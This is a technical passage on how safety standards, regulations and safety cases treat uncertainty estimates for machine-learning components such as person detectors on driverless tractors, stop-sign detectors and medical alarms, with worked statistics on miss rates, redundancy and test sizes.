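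One system can contain parts of different classes. The program libraries that run a neural network may belong to class I, while TR 5469 more often places deep learning models in class II or III. An uncertainty wrapper could belong to class I even if the network it monitors does not, because developers may treat a learned model as class I if they can analyse and verify it after training. A decision tree with a dozen leaves might qualify, but ISO and IEC warn that trees used in practice quickly become too complex to understand. This gives developers a reason to prefer a small tree over a random forest, even if the forest's estimates are slightly better.

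TR 5469 provides no test that separates class II from class III. Developers have to find additional methods and argue that these reduce the risk enough, which is disputed for a neural network that detects people. Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, calls it an open question how to verify and validate machine-learning subsystems in safety-critical applications.

### Uncertainty estimates in TR 5469

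TR 5469 supports runtime uncertainty handling more directly than IEC 61508. It interprets the table in IEC 61508 so that fault detection can mean checking for distribution shift or unfamiliar objects, and graceful degradation can be the response when an output becomes less certain. It mentions uncertainty wrappers as a way to evaluate an output, either for an automatic decision or to help a person decide whether to accept it. Developers may also use a limit on estimated uncertainty as an acceptance criterion, if they show how that limit fits the risk they accept for the whole system.

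In their report, ISO and IEC warn about overconfidence. They also say that developers of a monitor should consider which faults it detects, how those faults become visible at run time, how its performance compares with that of other monitors, and what the system does after a detection. If the monitor uses AI, developers have to justify how independent it is of the component it monitors. The report sets no minimum result for any of these points.

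A person who supervises the system can also introduce new risks. ISO and IEC give the example of a driver who takes control of an automated car because they do not know that the road is icy and cannot understand why the car is going so slowly. The car's estimate is right, and the driver's correction makes matters worse. Displaying the reason for the low speed, such as poor grip, might prevent this.

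The report's discussion of statistics resembles the calculation a wrapper uses. According to ISO and IEC, developers cannot obtain a hard upper limit on a learned component's error rate but can calculate a confidence interval on its maximum error if the test data are similar enough to operational data. They also consider it appropriate for test data to include rare but serious events in proportion to their risk rather than their frequency. This conflicts with the need for test data to resemble operational data unless developers reweight the results.

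Suppose that 1% of the people a tractor encounters are children lying in the crop, and that a miss is ten times as likely to injure them as anyone else. If test cases are chosen in proportion to risk, about 9% of them should involve these children. If the detector misses 10% of these children and 0.5% of everyone else, its miss rate is 0.6% in the field but 1.4% in the test. The test is better at revealing that the detector often misses children, but a bound on the miss rate calculated directly from the test does not apply in the field.

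TR 5469 also describes a change that an uncertainty estimator may be unable to detect. A model uses a distance sensor to judge how close a worker may safely come to a machine. If the factory later speeds up the machine, the safe distance increases, but the sensor's readings look the same as before. For instance, an arm that takes 0.3 seconds to react moves 0.3 metres in that time at 1 metre per second, and 0.6 metres at 2 metres per second. The model would go on approving the old distance with low uncertainty. Only requiring engineers to review the model whenever they change the machine would reliably prevent this error.

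For systems in service, ISO and IEC recommend using incident statistics as continuing evidence of safety and adding reported incidents to later tests. They also advise developers to write a protocol in advance that specifies what has to happen when the model changes. Medical device regulators have developed a similar idea further.

### The planned successor and two German documents

ISO/IEC TS 22440 is meant to turn this general advice into a technical specification with requirements. It has three parts:

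- **Part 1, requirements.** DIN's *Artificial intelligence* describes a document for use alongside functional safety standards. It will cover AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect people from a system using AI, and AI tools that developers use to design safety functions. The German project for this part began in February 2025.
- **Part 2, guidance.** ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* covers the same three uses, with details on machine learning and a general discussion of how security threats can affect safety. The series comes from a joint group of AI specialists and functional safety specialists.
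- **Part 3, examples.** ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* shows that the vote and comment period on the committee draft closed on 11 April 2026. At this stage national bodies can still ask for substantial changes.

It is unclear from the published scopes whether part 1 will require uncertainty estimates. Even a requirement to justify the chosen limit and confidence level would improve on TR 5469, because an assessor could then reject a system without that justification.

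Two German documents cover uncertainty in more detail. VDE-AR-E 2842-61 is a series of application rules for autonomous and cognitive systems that covers the whole life of a system. It treats uncertainty as a separate source of failure, alongside random hardware faults and systematic faults. DIN SPEC 92005 is entirely about uncertainty quantification in machine learning and gives developers a common vocabulary and guidance on methods. A DIN SPEC doesn't go through the full consensus process of a German standard, and neither document is binding in itself. They can help a manufacturer explain an uncertainty estimate to an assessor, but the acceptable error probability still has to come from a hazard analysis.

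### Road vehicles and railways

The car industry has the most developed set of standards. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise even when nothing has broken. The test car that hit a pedestrian in Tempe is an example, since it had reported no fault beforehand. The standard requires developers to look for conditions that trigger such hazards, reduce the risk from known conditions, and test for unknown ones. If they cannot improve the function enough, they can restrict where it operates or hand control to the driver. They must also watch for new hazards after release.

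UL's *Safety-Related Systems in Road Vehicles with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the example of a training set that lacks a certain type of animal. The omission can cause harm only when such an animal is on the road and the network overlooks it or mistakes it for something else. An uncertainty handler might help by slowing the car for an object missing from the training set. The developer would need evidence that it does, because Li and colleagues found that common detectors of unfamiliar inputs can fail at this task.

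*Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800), which ISO published in December 2024, is more specific. It extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI and concentrates on machine learning. Its chapter on safety requirements includes a section on managing uncertainty and another on choosing metrics and thresholds. Separate annexes cover architectural measures and typical performance metrics. The document applies both to AI that performs a vehicle function and to AI that serves as a safety mechanism, so it covers a learned uncertainty estimator as well as the detector it monitors.

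ISO/PAS 8800 helps carmakers argue that a particular project is safe, but it does not set ready-made limits. According to its introduction, AI has too many applications, and changes too fast, for detailed requirements on how to reach an acceptably low risk. Hazard analysis is outside the document's scope, so developers have to take the acceptable level of risk from ISO 26262, ISO 21448 or a more specific standard. After release, the carmaker has to collect field data, periodically re-evaluate the safety argument, and plan how to retrain and reapprove the model. ISO already lists the specification as due for revision.

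UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, takes a similar approach. It requires a safety case and lists many topics the case has to address, but it doesn't prescribe a technology or a pass mark for driving performance. Companies have to define safety performance indicators, which measure whether the assumptions in the safety case still hold. A robotaxi company could, for instance, track how long its cars wait in the road for a remote agent. During the San Francisco power cut, this figure would have shown that the company's fallback was no longer working as intended. An uncertainty estimate would count under the standard to the extent that the company can show its effect on risk.

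Railway standards are at an earlier stage. CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2026) is a draft amendment to EN 50716, the European standard for railway software, that covers AI and machine learning in software development. It mainly adds clarifications and guidance. The draft went out for public comment in April 2026, and publication is planned for April 2027.

### Medical devices and planned changes

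The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued draft guidance on AI-enabled medical devices in January 2025. The draft recommends that manufacturers report confidence intervals with their test results, examine performance in relevant patient groups, and describe how they will monitor the device in use. FDA guidance is not binding, but manufacturers who do not follow it have to convince the agency in another way.

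A confidence interval for a device's average performance is different from an uncertainty estimate for one patient. Suppose a deterioration alarm catches 98% of cases in a test, with a confidence interval from 97% to 99%. The interval shows how precisely the manufacturer has measured the average, but a nurse cannot use it to see that one patient's score is doubtful because two blood tests are missing. A manufacturer can also provide uncertainty estimates for individual patients, but then has to show that they are accurate and that staff understand them.

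The FDA has gone further in dealing with change. In December 2024 it issued final guidance on predetermined change control plans, in which a manufacturer describes modifications to a device before making them. The plan must explain how the manufacturer will develop and test each modification, and must assess its benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those modifications without a new application each time.

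Such a plan would suit the recalibration of an uncertainty estimate or an alarm threshold. The updated Epic sepsis model needed different alert thresholds at different hospitals, so a plan could allow each hospital a new threshold if local data meet a stated criterion. For a deterioration alarm, the criterion could be the limit of 2% missed cases calculated earlier. To show with 95% confidence that a new threshold meets this limit, a hospital must test it on 149 deteriorating patients without a miss. If one patient in 20 deteriorates, that takes about 3,000 hospital stays. A large hospital can collect these in weeks, but a small one may need a year, or may have to pool its data with other hospitals despite differences between their patients.

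### Gaps in agriculture and manufacturing

*Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) reports that the EU's Machinery Directive and its harmonised standards allow for software-based safety functions, but not for ones that use machine learning. It argues that the usual method, in which an integrity level determines a list of measures against faults, can hardly work for learned software. It proposes a structured safety argument for each system instead, an approach the researchers discussed with experts from industry, accident insurers and standards committees.

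Newer standards for farm machines and robots have closed only part of this gap. ISO 18497 still contains no binding detection rate. In the United States, ANSI's technical report *Functional Safety Of Artificial Intelligence For Machinery Applications* (2020) applies functional safety principles to AI in machines. It is also meant to help safety engineers, who know the hazards, work with data scientists, who know the software but may never have seen the machine. This division of knowledge is a problem for uncertainty handling because a data scientist can calibrate an uncertainty estimate very well for an error that doesn't matter.

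Neither sector has AI guidance as detailed as ISO/PAS 8800. The draft of IEC 62998-1 described earlier, with its "confidence information", comes closest to requiring runtime uncertainty handling. However, it covers sensors in general and does not solve the problem of testing a learned component on rare situations.

Without a common confidence level, buyers cannot compare products. Suppose two manufacturers each test a person detector in 10,000 independent encounters without a miss. One reports an upper bound of 0.03% on the miss rate at 95% confidence, and the other reports 0.07% at 99.9% confidence. The evidence is identical, yet only the first product appears to meet a limit of 0.05%. A standard could remove this difference by specifying the confidence level that manufacturers must use.

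### European law

The EU Machinery Regulation replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. Under the Regulation, an independent body must assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning, even if the manufacturer has followed harmonised standards. The same applies to machinery with such a system built in, but only for that system. The manufacturer must ensure that the machine cannot go beyond its defined task and space of movement, and that people can correct it at any time to keep it safe. The machine must also record data on its safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for a year.

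A person detector that keeps learning in the factory clearly evolves by itself. It is less clear whether the term covers a network that the manufacturer trained and froze beforehand. If it does, nearly every learned safety component would have to go to an independent assessor, but if it does not, the kind that manufacturers are most likely to sell would be exempt. TR 5469 offers little guidance on components that keep learning, because it assumes that learning has stopped at every level of use except D.

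The Regulation does not mention uncertainty estimates. A manufacturer could still use them to help comply, for example by keeping a robot within the space where its perception is reliable. The records would be more useful if they included the estimate and the handler's response, because investigators could then see whether the estimated uncertainty was high before a robot hurt someone.

The EU AI Act imposes broader duties on high-risk systems. As adopted in 2024, it counts AI as high-risk if the AI is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as machines or medical devices, and the product needs an independent assessment. Providers must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and state the accuracy in the instructions for use. The Act mentions backup and fail-safe plans as possible ways to achieve robustness. People who oversee the system must be able to interpret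 its output, disregard it and stop the system. Providers must also keep collecting performance data after the sale.

An uncertainty estimate could support several of these duties, but it is not compulsory. Its usefulness for oversight depends largely on what the user sees. Nurses would have a better basis for overriding the San Diego sepsis alarm if it showed them which patients it had labelled indeterminate, but they would also have more messages to read.

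The Act also allows a system that continues to learn after release to change without a new assessment, if the provider defined and documented those changes at the initial one. A manufacturer selling in both the EU and the United States could therefore use much of the same evidence for both.

A 2026 amendment postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 for uses listed in the Act itself, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A main reason was the delay in writing harmonised standards. A manufacturer who follows such a standard can presume that its product meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Without these standards, each manufacturer has to work out what "appropriate" accuracy means for its own product. Robot makers have less time than these dates suggest, because the Machinery Regulation applies about a year and a half before the AI Act's duties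 for regulated products.

### The documents compared

Monitoring after release is the most widely shared requirement. The documents are much less definite about what an uncertainty estimate has to achieve before release:

| Document | Is an estimate required for each output? | Confidence level for the estimate | Threshold for acting on it | Fallback | Monitoring in service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
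| IEC 61508 (2010) | No | None | None | Graceful degradation is a listed technique | Yes, but not specific to AI |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | No, but it describes several methods | Describes confidence intervals without setting a level | Possible as an acceptance criterion, with no figure | Describes backup functions and safe states | Recommended |
| ISO 21448 | No | None | None; the developer sets criteria for the remaining risk | Restricted operation or handover to the driver are options | Yes |
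| ISO/PAS 8800 | Depends on the safety requirements of the project | Left to the project | Guidance on choosing one, with no general figure | Guidance on architectural measures | Yes, with periodic re-evaluation |
| UL 4600 | No | Left to the safety case | Left to the safety case | The safety case has to justify it | Yes, through safety performance indicators |
| FDA guidance | No | Recommends confidence intervals for test results, not for each output | None | None prescribed | Recommended |
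| EU Machinery Regulation | No | None | None | The machine must stay within its defined task and space | Records of safety-related decisions |
| EU AI Act | No | None | None | Fail-safe plans are an option, and people must be able to stop the system | Yes |

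## Building and judging the safety case

No standard sets a pass mark for an uncertainty estimate, so a manufacturer has to convince an assessor that a particular machine is safe enough. Manufacturers usually do this with a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. It consists of claims, arguments, evidence and assumptions. A claim is a statement that could be true or false, such as "the tractor stops before it reaches a person". An argument explains why several narrow claims together establish a broader one. Evidence, such as a test report, supports the narrowest claims. An assumption is a statement the argument relies on without proof, such as "the tractor meets a person about once every ten hours".

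Engineers often draw a safety case as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, which calls claims "goals" and evidence "solutions". The drawing quickly shows an assessor which claims have no evidence beneath them, but not whether the evidence is good enough. Reviewers therefore search for defeaters, which are specific reasons a claim might be false despite its evidence. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* provides templates for recording defeaters in the safety case.

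Some researchers calculate a single figure for confidence in the whole argument, but Rueß and Burton warn that the usual methods can give implausible results. Suppose an assessor is 95% confident in each of five claims. Multiplying these figures gives 77% confidence that all five are true, but this is correct only if the doubts are unrelated. Otherwise, the correct figure could be anywhere from 75% to 95%. A list of unresolved doubts is more useful to an assessor than a single figure.

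### The AMLAS method

Researchers at the University of York developed a method for learned components called AMLAS, short for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, divide the work into six stages:

1. **Scope.** Engineers decide which of the machine's safety requirements the learned component has to meet.
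2. **Requirements.** They translate these into measurable performance, such as a highest miss rate, and state the conditions in which it must hold.
3. **Data.** They specify what the data must contain and check that they do.
4. **Learning.** They record how they trained and chose the model, and why.
5. **Verification.** They test the model on data that its developers have not seen.
6. **Deployment.** They install the component, test the complete system and show how it copes with errors.

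Each AMLAS stage has an argument pattern that developers fill in for their own system. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS to an emergency brake that detects pedestrians and counts 34 items of safety evidence from the full process.

Runtime uncertainty handling belongs mainly to the sixth stage. Developers have to predict how the component will err and keep a log of these errors. They then have to show that the system detects any error that could violate a safety requirement and responds acceptably. For example, if a pedestrian detector is approved only for daylight, the car measures the light and returns control to the driver when it gets too dark. Hawkins and colleagues also accept that redundancy from components that do not learn can reduce what developers have to prove about the learned component.

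AMLAS does not establish how much evidence is enough. It takes the acceptable risk as given, and it mainly covers components that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before release. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) lists open questions, including how to define precise measures for safety requirements and how to monitor whether the evidence remains valid in service.

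### A safety case for the driverless tractor

The main claim for the tractor could be that, in the permitted fields, it fails to stop in time for at most one in 100,000 of the people it meets. It could fail because the detector misses someone in familiar conditions while the estimated uncertainty is low, because the tractor is outside its conditions of use without detecting this, or because it stops too late. The manufacturer could allow six failures of the first kind per million encounters and two of each of the others. Each of these limits is harder to prove than the overall one. Showing with 99.9% confidence that the detector meets its limit takes about 1.15 million encounters without a failure, compared with 690,000 for the overall limit.

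The argument needs five supporting claims.

**The requirement is right.** The evidence is a hazard analysis, records of how often people enter the fields, and perhaps a probabilistic model like that of Adam and colleagues, which shows how much warnings and detection each reduce the risk. The strongest doubt is about the number of encounters, because the limit would have to be 100 times stricter beside a busy footpath, as calculated earlier. The manufacturer could exclude such fields or base the limit on the busiest permitted field.

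**The uncertainty estimate is an upper bound within the conditions of use.** The evidence is a count of errors in calibration encounters, followed by a test on new encounters, with separate results for people who stand, kneel or lie down. The test has to run on the tractor's own computer because adapting a network to different hardware can change its accuracy. Paterson and colleagues give the example of developers storing a network's weights less precisely to fit a smaller computer, which can make the network less accurate.

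The strongest doubt concerns people missing from the data. If annotators label people in the same images that the detector uses, they will overlook anyone completely hidden by grass, and the test won't record a miss when the detector fails to find that person. Testers can avoid this by placing dummies at known positions and counting a miss whenever the tractor fails to detect one, even if no human could see it in the image.

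**The tractor detects when it leaves its conditions of use.** The evidence for this claim comes from tests with snow, dust, darkness and a dirty lens. Suppose 1% of encounters with people happen outside the permitted conditions and, in the worst case, the detector misses every person in them. To stay within two failures per million encounters, the checks can overlook at most one in 5,000 of the encounters outside those conditions. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report for the UK's nuclear regulator, advises against relying heavily on monitors to detect unfamiliar inputs. It suggests that developers may have to choose narrower conditions that software can check. For the tractor, these might be daylight above a measured level and crops below 30 centimetres. The strongest reason to doubt the claim is that a condition nobody listed could also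 make the detector fail.

**The tractor reaches its fallback in time.** The evidence comes from stopping tests on slopes and with full loads, timed from the moment a person becomes visible. The strongest doubt is that someone may appear too close for any detector to help. With the delays assumed earlier for the orchard robot, a tractor moving at 3 metres per second needs 4.35 metres to stop, so it would hit a child who runs out from behind a hedge 3 metres ahead. At half that speed, it would stop in 1.6 metres. The safety case therefore needs a speed limit near hedges, however good the uncertainty estimate is.

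**The manufacturer checks the assumptions while the system is in use.** Paterson and colleagues distinguish online monitoring, which checks the component's performance while it runs, from offline monitoring, which looks for changes that make the requirements unsuitable. They mention an AI system for diagnosing prostate cancer whose use revealed a hazard missing from the original analysis. The system could correctly detect cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue.

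The evidence for the tractor would be a log that lists, for each assumption, a measurement, a limit and the person who must act when the limit is passed. The strongest doubt about this evidence is that the tractor cannot record people it fails to detect. A fleet of 1,000 tractors, each working 500 hours a year, would have 50,000 encounters a year. The fleet would fail to stop about once every two years if it just met its limit, and about five times a year at ten times the limit. The manufacturer could notice the difference only if farmers reported collisions and near misses or another sensor recorded them.

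### The BSI example of a stop-sign detector

*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), published by BSI, is a worked example for the automotive specification ISO/PAS 8800. Its five-part argument for a network that detects stop signs runs from the safety requirements to verification. The network must detect a sign correctly in 95% of the images taken within 80 metres of it and place it within 1.2 metres of its true position. It must also avoid false detections in more than 99% of the images without a sign.

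Hawkins combines these requirements into one measure, mean average precision, which reflects missed signs, false detections and position errors. The network has to score at least 0.90 in specified ranges of rain, fog, glare, darkness, damage and obstruction. A single score makes it easy for developers to compare models, but fewer false detections can offset more missed signs, so developers have to show separately that a score of 0.90 satisfies each original requirement.

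The 95% requirement has the same problem as the tractor's miss rate per image. At 50 km/h, a car travels 80 metres in 5.8 seconds and takes about 58 images at ten per second. Missing three of them at random would be harmless. But if plants cover one sign in 20 and the network misses it in every image, it still meets the requirement, though the car may drive past 5% of stop signs. Hawkins starts from a permitted number of missed signs per 1,000 miles but does not give the number, so readers cannot check the conversion.

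An assessor would also have to question the data. The car is meant for British roads, but its roughly 52,000 images come from Germany and from a different camera. The developers removed signs that do not apply in Britain and argued that the cameras perform comparably. To test the network in fog, they added artificial haze to the images, and the network kept its score of 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5. An assessor needs to know how far a driver could see at that level. Hawkins and colleagues similarly warn in the AMLAS guidance that a proof about small changes in pixel values reveals little about performance in rain.

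The stop-sign example is more detailed than the tractor case on requirements, data and training, but it ends before the car enters service. It also contains no uncertainty estimate for individual outputs. The nearest equivalent is a check that rejects images that are too dark, too noisy or from a damaged camera, and that could put the car into a safe state. Hawkins describes the example as a single pass through a process that developers would normally repeat, and it does not cover every requirement of ISO/PAS 8800. An assessor given only this argument for a real car would therefore have to ask for evidence on the fallback and on monitoring in service.

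### Whether uncertainty estimates should carry the safety claim

Researchers disagree about how much of a safety case should depend on runtime estimates. The main argument for using them is that fixed worst-case assumptions can make a machine unusable. Suppose a tractor's laser scanner detects people up to 10 metres away in clear air but only up to 2 metres away in thick dust. If the tractor reacts in half a second and brakes at 2 metres per second squared, it can safely drive at up to 5.4 metres per second in clear air and 2 metres per second in dust. A designer who always assumes dust makes jobs in clear air take 2.7 times as long.

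Rueß and Burton want autonomous systems to use uncertainty measures where they can no longer hand control to a person. For example, an emergency braking system that is unsure of another car's position could gather more information before choosing a manoeuvre. They accept that a conventional monitor and a safe backup can remove AI from the safety-critical path, but they think this suits only a small class of systems and does not support autonomy or continued learning.

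The opposing argument is that safety must rest on an independent channel that engineers can verify by conventional methods. Adelard concludes that AI components cannot currently be as reliable as conventional software, and warns against interpreting a model's confidence value as a probability or using it in reliability calculations. This warning applies fully to softmax scores, but less to uncertainty wrappers, which calculate their bounds from counted errors. It still applies in part to wrappers because they depend on calibration data that resemble the data encountered in operation.

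Schneider and colleagues support parts of both positions. They want machines to assess the current risk instead of assuming the worst case, but they rely on redundant channels for safety because nobody can yet produce strong evidence that a learned component will always work as intended. They add that the uncertainty from a wrapper is often so high that the system would take protective action too frequently.

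Using an estimate to improve performance without affecting safety is difficult. If an estimate of the dust allows the tractor to drive at 5.4 metres per second, the tractor needs 10 metres to stop, but the scanner may detect a person only 2 metres away. In the convoy, if the estimate of the leading vehicle's grip on the road is too low, the follower expects the leader to brake more gently than it can, and keeps too close. A designer can test for this problem by assuming that the estimate is wrong and checking whether the conventional channel still prevents harm. If it does not, the safety case has to include evidence of how often the estimate is wrong.

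The independent channel also has limits. Adelard points out that developers use AI for tasks that conventional software cannot do, so a conventional replacement is unlikely to exist. A safeguard does not need to do the whole task, but it may not work in all conditions. For example, a laser scanner that works well on bare ground is a poor safeguard in tall grass.

### What redundancy can and cannot add

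The lowest error bound from the traffic-sign wrapper described earlier was 0.72%. If a person detector had a similar bound of 1% per output, that bound would be 1,000 times the tractor's limit of 0.001% per encounter. An encounter spans successive images, so the actual gap depends on how the errors on those images are related. But a handler that required uncertainty below 0.001% on every output would reject them all, and the tractor would never move.

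The voting rule used earlier requires six detections in twelve images. With a miss rate of 1% per image and independent errors, the detector would overlook a person about once in 130 billion encounters. If each cause of error instead lasted for the whole encounter, the detector would overlook one person in 100. It could meet the limit of one in 100,000 only if no more than about one miss in 1,000 had such a lasting cause. The traffic-sign study is discouraging because combining ten images only roughly halved the error rate.

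A second sensor can help more if it fails for different reasons. The probability that both a camera and a scanner miss someone is

P(both miss) = P(camera misses) × P(scanner misses, given that the camera misses).

If the camera misses 1% of people, the scanner may miss only one in 1,000 of those people. It is not enough for the scanner to miss one in 1,000 people overall, because difficult cases tend to defeat both sensors. If p and q are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between misses, the probability that both fail is

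pq + ρ√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q)).

With p = 0.01, q = 0.001 and no correlation, this gives exactly one in 100,000. A correlation of only 0.01 raises it to 4.1 in 100,000, about four times the limit. Testers would probably not notice, since 10,000 encounters would have about a 66% chance of containing no joint miss.

Adding sensors also cannot prevent misses from a cause that affects all of them. Suppose tall grass accounts for 5% of the camera's misses and always hides those people from the scanner too. The two sensors then miss at least 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005 of all people, or one in 2,000. A third sensor that cannot detect people through grass would not lower this minimum. The manufacturer would have to find a sensor that can, restrict the tractor to short crops, or keep people out of the field.

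In short crops, a conventionally assured scanner could therefore provide most of the claimed risk reduction, and uncertainty handling could provide a small part that testers can check separately. For example, if the scanner misses one person in 10,000, the learned channel and its handler need to catch only nine in ten of those people. To show this with 99.9% confidence, testers would need 66 scanner misses, all of them caught by the learned channel and its handler. They would need about 69,000 encounters to show the scanner's miss rate. Testers could provoke the 66 misses with dummies, but they would have to show that these misses resemble natural ones. In tall crops, the available evidence supports neither channel strongly enough, so the tractor would need an attendant or a fence.

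Adelard describes another possible justification, that AI prevents greater risks than it introduces. Driverless tractors could prevent many of the accidents that happen when people climb on and off. An assessor should still examine who bears the remaining risk, because a farm worker might benefit while a child on a footpath faces a new danger.

### Faults an assessor should look for

| Fault | Sign |
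|---|---|
| The requirement assumes too few encounters | The encounter rate has no source, or comes only from quiet fields |
| The case confuses images with people | It gives a miss rate per image but no count of people missed for a whole encounter |
| Developers treat a confidence score as a probability | The handler has a threshold of 99%, but nobody has counted errors among outputs that score 99% |
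| The sample is smaller than it looks | The report counts thousands of images but not the people, fields and days they came from |
| The test data are not new | The same people or fields appear in calibration and testing, or developers adjusted a threshold after seeing the test results |
| Hidden people are missing from the data | All the labels come from the images that the detector uses |
| Two sensors share a cause of failure | The case multiplies their miss rates without testing both in the same dust or grass |
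| An estimate described as improving only performance also affects safety | The machine cannot stop in time if the estimate is wrong |
| The stopping test omits part of the delay | Timing starts at the alarm and not when the person becomes visible |
| The safe settings are unusable | The case gives no number of needless stops per shift, or operators have a way to bypass the detector |
| The tested software differs from the product | Version numbers do not match, or only the product uses a compressed network |
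| Monitoring has no consequences | The plan lists data to collect, but no value at which someone must restrict or withdraw the machine |
| The authors did not look for defeaters | The case contains no unresolved doubts, or answers them without new evidence |
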